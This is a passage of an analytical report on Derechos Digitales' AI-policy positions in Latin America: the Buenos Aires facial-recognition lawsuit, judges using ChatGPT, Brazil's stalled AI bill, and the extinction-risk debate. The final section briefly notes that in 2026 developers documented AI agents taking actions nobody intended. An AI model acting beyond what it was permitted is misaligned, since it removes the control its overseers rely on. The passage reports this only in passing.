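ODIA, an Argentine group that works on technology law, sued the city. Mantilla and Camacho date the suit to 2019, but its file number is from 2020 and it challenges a law that the city legislature passed in October 2020. Derechos Digitales filed an *amicus curiae* brief, which describes the suit as a request to check the city's rules against the constitution and international human rights treaties.

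The first judge refused to suspend the system. ODIA appealed, and the case went to another judge, Roberto Gallardo, according to La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022). He ordered the suspension in April 2022. La Nación's *La justicia obligó al gobierno porteño a suspender el sistema de reconocimiento* quotes his finding that the city had acted in an "illegitimate and arbitrary" way over the detention of a woman who should not have been on the wanted list. He had also found unlawful access to the biometric data of millions of people, including politicians, judges and journalists, according to El Marplatense's *La Justicia detectó el uso irregular de datos biométricos en CABA*.

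Some accounts date the suspension to 2023, probably because the litigation continued into that year. A ruling in July 2022 removed Gallardo from the case. The first-instance judgment, *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA sobre amparo* (2022), followed on 7 September, and an appeal ruling on 28 April 2023 went against the city. By law, the city could search only for people on the national list of fugitives. Canal Abierto's *Revés judicial para el Gran Hermano porteño* (2023) reports CELS's claim that the city had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on it.

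The claimants said that the city had processed biometric data on more than 7.5 million people, while the wanted list had about 40,000 names. By those figures, more than 99% of the people were not wanted, even if every fugitive was among them. The city had a reason to get photographs of the fugitives from the national identity registry, but it needed only about 40,000. Its agreement with the registry required it to destroy the data once it no longer needed them and to record the destruction in front of a registry official, according to Ministerio Público Fiscal (2023).

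Trade secrecy makes it hard to audit the software. Costa, in *Sistema de Reconocimiento Facial de Prófugos*, argues that the April 2023 ruling neglected both this secrecy and the way the city bought the program. A bill before Argentina's lower house, Cámara de Diputados (2025), would give independent auditors full access and stop suppliers from invoking trade secrets. Even without the code, auditors could estimate an error rate by having volunteers walk past the cameras and counting the wrong matches, so secrecy is a poor excuse for not having one.

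Brodersen reported that the system was still inactive at the end of December 2025, the latest date for which its status is confirmed. The city has meanwhile added cameras, and Amnesty International reported in August 2026 that the city was seeking contracts for more surveillance tools.

Mantilla and Camacho present this case and one from São Paulo as prohibitions of facial recognition, which overstates both. Gallardo suspended one city's system, and others in Argentina still operate. In São Paulo, consumer and human rights groups sued ViaQuatro, a company that runs a metro line, over doors with cameras that measured passengers' reactions to advertisements. In 2021 a court ordered the company to stop collecting passengers' data without their explicit consent and to pay 100,000 reais in damages. The ruling still allowed collection with consent, and the case did not involve policing.

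### Arrests and errors

Officials in Buenos Aires defend the system by pointing to arrests. Emmanuel Ferrario, who was deputy head of the city government when Gallardo suspended the system, said in a tweet that facial recognition had led to the arrest of more than 2,000 murderers and rapists. El Cronista's *El vicejefe de Gobierno porteño cruzó a Milei* reports that he was attacking Milei, then a member of congress, for sharing posts about the ruling. If the figure is right, it is a serious argument for the system. But Ferrario's tweet included no supporting data, and the figure doesn't show how many of these people the police would have caught anyway or whether crime fell. To measure the effect on crime, researchers would have to compare similar districts with and without the cameras.

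The public does want security. Badillo (2023), in *Navigating the complexities of facial recognition for public security in Latin America*, links the spread of the cameras to high rates of crime and violence. Caeiro (2022), in *Regulating facial recognition in Latin America*, accepts that security worries matter, but also points to skilful marketing by surveillance companies and politicians' faith in technical solutions.

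Police forces rarely disclose how often facial recognition software is wrong. Biometric Update's *Brazilian groups call for ban on facial recognition* describes a study that asked Brazilian agencies how many people the software had wrongly flagged. Most gave no information, and others called it confidential. Electronic Frontier Foundation and ARTICLE 19's *Aportación técnica en el marco de la audiencia temática regional* points out that even a low error rate can affect many people. Suppose a city's cameras check a million people a day, 20 of whom are fugitives. The software recognises 18 of the fugitives and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else, so the police receive about 118 alerts, 100 of them for innocent people. Many residents might accept this in return for 18 arrests if officers check a document and let innocent people go within two minutes, but officers who detain people before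 checking would lock up 100 innocent people a day.

Carolina Martínez Elebi, who co-wrote AlSur's second survey, told Brodersen that states should ban facial recognition for surveillance in public spaces. She argues that it fails the tests of necessity and proportionality because it scans everyone, while the police could use targeted investigations, court-ordered measures or ordinary cameras instead. That is a strong legal argument, although those methods may find fewer fugitives. She also claims that the technology produces systematic errors, which is harder to verify for Latin America because agencies do not disclose their error rates.

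### Chatbots in the courts

Derechos Digitales' concern about AI in the courts has shifted from tools that sort cases, such as Colombia's PretorIA, to chatbots that write text. Mantilla and Camacho describe several incidents:

- **Colombia, 2023:** A judge in Cartagena used ChatGPT to find the relevant case law and develop the reasoning in a case about an autistic child's access to health care.
- **Colombia, 2024:** A criminal court in Pereira copied ChatGPT's answer to a calculation into its ruling on a fatal traffic accident.
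- **Peru, 2023:** A court in southern Lima used ChatGPT to work out a father's share of child maintenance.
- **Brazil, 2023:** A federal judge in the state of Acre issued a ruling that relied on a precedent ChatGPT had invented. When this came out, he blamed his staff.

Mantilla and Camacho object that judges trusted the output without checking it, and that the parties may not know a judge used a chatbot to help decide their case. Court staff may also be sending personal data to a foreign company whose privacy policy does not match local law. The objection to using a text generator for arithmetic has weakened, because newer models calculate far more reliably than those of 2023. But a father ordered to pay still needs to see how the court reached the sum. The incidents do not show how common the practice is, and judges who do not disclose it are hard to detect.

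Some institutions have adopted generative AI officially. Brazil's Supreme Court introduced a tool called MarIA in December 2024 to summarise opinions and prepare reports on appeals. Prosecutors in Buenos Aires had used a system called Prometea since 2017 to predict rulings, and turned to ChatGPT in 2024. (Mantilla and Camacho call the older system "Pretoria", which invites confusion with the Colombian one.)

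Colombia's Constitutional Court set out twelve criteria for judges' use of AI in ruling T-323 of 2024. Judges may use a tool like ChatGPT, but it must not replace their own reasoning, and they must disclose where and how they used it, verify its output and protect personal data. The court also ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines, which it did that December. Mantilla and Camacho complain that the guidelines leave each judge to assess how a tool affects privacy, due process and the parties' other rights. A judge with a heavy caseload and performance targets has little time for that and little incentive to admit using a chatbot. This is a reasonable prediction, but they give no figures on compliance.

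Brazil relies more on a central body. Rules its National Council of Justice issued in 2025 explicitly allow judges to use AI to draft decisions. They class systems as excessive, high or low risk, ban those of excessive risk, and put a national committee in charge of supervision. Mantilla and Camacho warn that the AI bill before Brazil's congress uses different risk classes and gives oversight to other bodies.

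### The proposed moratorium

Mantilla and Camacho want the Inter-American system's rapporteur to recommend a moratorium on adopting AI in the judiciary until states have regulated it from a human rights perspective. They add that where such rules are missing, courts should use only systems that have passed human rights and data protection impact assessments. These requests are hard to reconcile, because a moratorium would exclude every new system until there are rules, while the assessments would allow some earlier. Assessment is easier to defend, because the organisation's own study of PretorIA found no harm to privacy, and a general moratorium would block a similar search tool along with a chatbot that drafts judgments.

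A moratorium on adoption might also fail to stop the conduct that prompted it. Judges in Colombia, Peru and Brazil used a public chatbot on their own initiative, and they could still do so if their courts bought no AI systems. Requiring judges to mark any passage a chatbot drafted, and ordering a new hearing if they concealed its use, would address those cases more directly.

Slow courts violate rights too. Mantilla and Camacho acknowledge that Colombia's judges have too many cases and too few staff. For a patient who needs a court order to get treatment, a late decision may be worse than a prompt one that a judge wrote with AI and checked properly. But there is little evidence that AI makes courts faster. The results of a Prometea pilot at Paraguay's Supreme Court, for example, never became public. A court could test this by randomly assigning similar cases to judges with and without a tool,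 then comparing how long the cases took and how often higher courts overturned the decisions.

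## How does it think AI should be governed, and why does it object to models from the Global North?

Derechos Digitales wants binding laws that require governments and companies to examine how an AI system could affect human rights before they use it. Some of its proposals resemble European law, but it objects to copying that law unless regulators can enforce it and the people it affects have a say. Its weakest argument about the Global North is that warnings of human extinction serve the AI companies.

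### Duties in place of voluntary ethics

Many governments and companies have published principles of AI ethics, but there is usually no penalty for breaking them. Suppose a labour ministry promises that its job-matching software will be fair, and the software then stops showing a cleaner any vacancies. She can complain, but she can go to court only if a law obliges the ministry to explain and correct the result.

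The Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares 138 countries and jurisdictions, supports the case for enforceable duties. Nicolás Grossman and Gloria Guerrero present the index in the report on the 2024 Rio workshop by Derechos Digitales. They write that most countries have no rules to guarantee fundamental rights where AI is involved. Where such rules exist, there is often no way to enforce them.

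One of the main duties the organisation proposes is a human rights impact assessment, which is most useful before a system is launched. According to Mantilla and Camacho, Paraguay's labour ministry launched the employment portal EmpleaPY without first analysing the risks to jobseekers' privacy. An assessment would have required the ministry to list the data it collected, decide who could see them, and correct any problems before jobseekers registered. But the agency that wants a system often carries out the assessment itself, and if it has already signed the contract, it has a reason to find little risk. An outside body with the power to reject poor assessments would help, though it would need staff and money.

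Where safeguards cannot protect people's rights, Derechos Digitales wants a ban or a moratorium, such as the one it proposes for AI in the courts. A ban suits uses that do harm even when the software works, such as identifying everyone at a peaceful march, while a moratorium makes more sense for a fault the state can fix.

Derechos Digitales also wants affected groups to take part in decisions. Brazil's emergency aid programme required applicants to confirm their identity by text message or other electronic means. Mantilla and Camacho object that this ignored poor connectivity among Indigenous people, traditional communities and quilombolas, whose ancestors escaped slavery. Members of those communities could have pointed out the problem before the launch. A government paying out emergency money within days has little time to consult them, but a national employment service isn't under that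 time pressure.

### Who took part in writing the rules

Derechos Digitales has also studied participation in AI policy. In 2022 it compared how Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay drew up their national AI strategies, and in 2024 it examined the hearings held by the commission of jurists that drafted Brazil's AI bill. National strategies influence what public bodies buy, even though they are not laws. Colombia's prosecutors, for instance, acquired Fiscal Watson under national strategies that Mantilla and Camacho describe as "techno-optimist" and aimed at efficiency.

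The Brazilian commission had 18 members. According to the bill's explanatory statement, it heard more than 70 specialists from civil society, government, universities and business, and received 102 written submissions. Most of the systems in the organisation's case studies received far less consultation. But a specialist in data protection may not know what happens when a family in a remote village tries to appeal against a refusal. The totals also don't show whether the evidence changed the draft, which researchers could check by comparing each submission with the later versions of the text.

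The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, then held its own consultation. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted 12 public hearings on the bill between 20 May and 30 September 2025.

### Brazil's AI bill

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the jurists' draft as bill 2338/2023. According to Correio Braziliense (2025), the Senate's version also incorporated parts of seven other proposals, including a bill the Chamber had already passed.

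The bill classifies AI systems by risk and requires an algorithmic impact assessment for those that are high-risk. The jurists' draft required suppliers to first determine a system's risk level in a preliminary assessment, but the Senate made that step optional for most systems. Suppose a company sells software to a city for ranking public housing applicants and describes it as an office tool. If nobody has to check that description before the sale, the impact assessment may never take place unless a regulator notices.

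Brasil de Fato named the National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta among those resisting the bill before the committee vote in December 2024. Aos Fatos, a Brazilian fact-checking outlet, counted 83 lobbying visits. The rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, removed some passages to reach a deal between the government and the opposition, but Brasil de Fato connects that deal to a dispute over disinformation and the integrity of information. The visits show that lobbyists had access to lawmakers, but they do not prove that companies were responsible for the weaker assessment rules.

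The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024 in a symbolic vote, which does not record how each senator voted. Three senators spoke against it, according to Congresso em Foco. The Senate sent it to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*.

The bill has made little progress since. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* reports that the Chamber's rapporteur was still writing his report and that Motta wanted to reach an agreement with the Senate first, which would save time because any amendments by the Chamber must go back to the Senate. In July, Congress postponed the vote until after the elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). By 1 October the bill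 had 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). A separate bill, 846/2026, would regulate AI in the public sector, a subject closer to the organisation's own research.

On 23 November 2026 the bill was still stalled in the Chamber. *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs* (Leitão, 2026) attributes the delay to an organised group of deputies aligned with the technology platforms. Those deputies are probably part of the reason, but the unfinished report and the attached proposals also slowed the bill. According to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026), the bill would also make AI developers pay copyright holders, so companies have a financial reason to oppose it that is unrelated to impact assessments.

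A new Brazilian Congress with a far-right majority takes office in February 2027. Fleck and Martins (2026) report in *Will Brazil Approve Digital Markets Bill Before New Congress Takes Office?* that any regulation of technology will then be extremely hard to pass.

### European rules without European regulators

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for high-risk systems and requires many public bodies to assess how these systems affect fundamental rights. Derechos Digitales supports similar safeguards, but objects when governments copy the European text without the institutions that make it work.

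Chile shows the difficulty of enforcing European-style rules without an established regulator. Its government introduced an AI bill in May 2024 with risk classes much like the European ones, and the Chamber of Deputies sent its version to the Senate in October 2025. The original bill gave enforcement to a data protection agency that did not yet exist. A new agency has to hire engineers, write guidance and win its first court cases before companies have much reason to fear it. Until then, people have a legal right to complain about automated decisions, but nobody investigates their complaints.

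Brazil has a similar problem. The Senate's bill provides for a national system of AI regulation and governance, but in May Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) reported that the government had a companion bill to create that system. Congress therefore had to decide both what duties to impose and which body would enforce them.

Copying European law has advantages, though. A company that already sells in Europe can reuse much of its paperwork, and a small country can learn from European guidance and court rulings. Waiting for strong institutions before passing a law could also take years, because governments seldom fund a regulator that has no law to enforce. A better response to the organisation's objection would be to include a budget and a start date for the regulator in the bill.

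### One company, three markets

In 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy so that it could train AI on users' public posts. It paused the plan in the European Union that June after Ireland's data protection regulator intervened. In July Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' data. It lifted the order at the end of August after Meta agreed to inform users better and make it easier for them to object. Derechos Digitales contrasts these cases with Colombia, which also has a data protection law but is a much smaller market. It argues that large companies treat people differently under similar laws, depending on how much their market is worth.

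Market size is a plausible explanation, because losing access to Brazil would cost Meta far more than losing access to Colombia. But regulators also stepped in in both Europe and Brazil, so the difference may come from enforcement. If market size is decisive, small countries need to act together, perhaps through a common regional demand, but if enforcement is, Colombia's regulator could get better treatment by issuing its own order. Researchers could test which explanation is right by looking at how Meta responded to regulators' orders in other small markets.

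### Investment and existing laws

Businesses reply that strict rules will reduce investment in the region and slow the adoption of useful technology. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, lists efficiency, lower costs and competitiveness among AI's benefits. It also complains that the lack of a specific law creates legal uncertainty, so it does not simply oppose regulation. Jornal Empresas e Negócios published a more critical argument that the bill in its existing form could undermine the predictability it is meant to provide.

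The concern about cost is reasonable. If an impact assessment costs $20,000, a large bank will hardly notice, but a start-up with a $50,000 contract may give up and leave the market to a foreign supplier. Rules can also delay products. After the Brazilian order in 2024, Meta suspended its generative AI tools in the country for a time, but it stayed in the market, and users got better information about their data as a result. Limiting full assessments to systems that can seriously harm people, and publishing free templates for small firms, would reduce the cost without dropping the requirement.

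Some countries in the region have already passed AI laws, which complicates Mantilla and Camacho's claim that none has adequate legislation on the state's use of AI. In 2023, Peru passed a law to promote AI, and the regulations it issued in September 2025 prohibit some uses and set duties for high-risk systems, including those used by public bodies. El Salvador's 2025 law creates a national AI agency but mainly aims to encourage development.

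Their claim therefore depends on the word "adequate". It is easy to defend for El Salvador, because a law that promotes an industry does little for people wronged by a public system. It is harder to defend for Peru. The police there announced the use of facial recognition at protests in the same month that the regulations were issued, but the regulations had not yet taken effect, so the announcement does not show that the regulations failed. A fair test is whether Peruvian agencies now assess high-risk systems and whether any agency has been penalised for not doing so.

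### Forums and indices

Derechos Digitales also objects to where global AI rules come from. In its report on the Rio workshop, it complains that regulatory debates follow agendas and timetables that are not always known, and that they generally leave out civil society and Latin American countries. Workshop participants said that institutions from the Global North dominate the main forums and produce most of the technical knowledge about AI.

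This is a credible account from people who try to take part, but the organisers invited participants who largely share their concerns. A count of who speaks at international meetings, and whose amendments are adopted, would be stronger evidence. The participants also dreamed of a world social forum on technology without the large companies. Activists could speak more freely there, but the forum could not make companies change their behaviour.

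The Global Index on Responsible AI is partly a response to this imbalance. Grossman and Guerrero say that it is coordinated from the Global South and that 15 organisations, mostly from there, check its method. Its first edition covers 18 countries in Latin America and 41 in Africa, and looks at 19 subjects, such as gender equality, workers' rights and access to remedies. In Latin America, civil society and universities were more active than governments on several of these subjects, including bias and labour protection.

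The index was coordinated from the Global South but partly funded by Canadian public money, so some dependence remains. Its scores can also hide whether promises have had any effect. International cooperation scored highest of the 19 subjects, but that score measures commitments, which are easier to make than to carry out. At the workshop, UNESCO's Dafna Feinholz said that monitoring how countries implement AI systems is one of the greatest challenges for international bodies.

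### Data colonialism

The scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias popularised the term "data colonialism" for taking data from people's lives on a large scale for profit. They helped found Tierra Común, one of the networks that organised the Rio workshop. In the workshop report's foreword, Fernanda Bruno, Jamila Venturini and Paola Ricaurte extend the criticism to labour and natural resources. They write that AI depends on databases, the people who label and filter them, models, minerals, energy and water, and on public power grids, roads and telecommunications. Companies elsewhere earn much of the profit, while Latin America bears some of the environmental and social harm.

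A company could train a model on posts by Bolivian users, pay workers in the region low rates to label them, and sell the finished service to a Bolivian ministry for dollars. Even if each contract were legal, most of the gain would leave the country. The best argument for the comparison with colonialism is that it draws attention to this whole process, from data collection and labelling to sale, and not only to the model's errors.

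The comparison is less exact in other ways. Many users get services they value in return for their data, and labelling work may pay better than the local alternatives. The foreword also cites lithium mining's damage to Indigenous communities in Chile, but electric cars account for most of the demand for lithium, so AI is responsible for only a small part of that harm. The remedies also differ, since an AI law can regulate how a company uses personal data, but protecting a village's water or a worker's wage mostly depends on mining permits and labour law.

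### The dispute over extinction

In October 2026 Nicole Solano Chavarría, in a column for Derechos Digitales, extended the criticism to the stories that companies tell about AI. She writes that large companies used to promise AI would save humanity, and that the public now hears it could end the species. In her view, both stories present technology as having a will of its own and an inevitable future. She argues that AI results from human decisions, so people should ask who is developing it and in whose interest. She adds that the story of an all-powerful machine helps companies avoid responsibility, inflates investors' expectations and influences regulation around the world.

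Solano Chavarría begins with what she calls the trap of the "human" machine. She argues that the way people describe a technology affects how they understand its power. For example, a newspaper might report that an algorithm refused a family's benefit, when in fact the ministry refused it using faulty software. Readers may then forget the minister who approved the criteria and the company that supplied the software, and not know who should answer for the refusal.

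Other writers in Spanish made similar arguments that autumn. In *Contener a Silicon Valley y otros empeños difíciles* (2026), the philosopher Antonio Diéguez argues that the elite in control of AI stirs up fear of an apocalypse so that it can act without regulation. In *Distracción, 'marketing' y cero responsabilidades*, Villarreal (2026) reports that some experts see the panic as marketing and a distraction.

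The point about responsibility is right, but it does not show that the danger is fictitious. Engineers and officials decide how to build a dam, and it can still burst and flood a town. If AI could cause a disaster, choosing to build it makes people more responsible for preventing one. In 2026, AI developers also documented agents taking actions nobody had intended, so a system can be autonomous in practice without having a will of its own.

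The warnings also come from outside the companies. Academics such as Yoshua Bengio signed a well-known statement on extinction risk in 2023, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The column's example fits its argument badly. It links to a news story about an Anthropic researcher who resigned because he believed AI could kill people before 2030. This is apparently Jacob Coxon, who resigned on 9 September and accused both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *El apocalipsis antes de la IA y las gramáticas de la extinción* (Stillo Mello, 2026). Someone who resigns and accuses the companies is unlikely to be marketing for them, even if the idea of a very powerful product attracts investors.

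Her argument is more convincing as a warning about attention, because lawmakers have limited time and a family that has lost its benefit cannot wait for them to settle what AI may do in 2030. Derechos Digitales' *New tech, new rules* explains that the organisation's campaigns likewise present surveillance as part of everyday life. Still, lawmakers can often address present harms and future risks with the same measures, such as testing before release, public reporting of incidents and the power to stop a system. The two aims do conflict if a law covers only the most powerful models, because it would exempt the simple scoring formula that took away the family's benefit.
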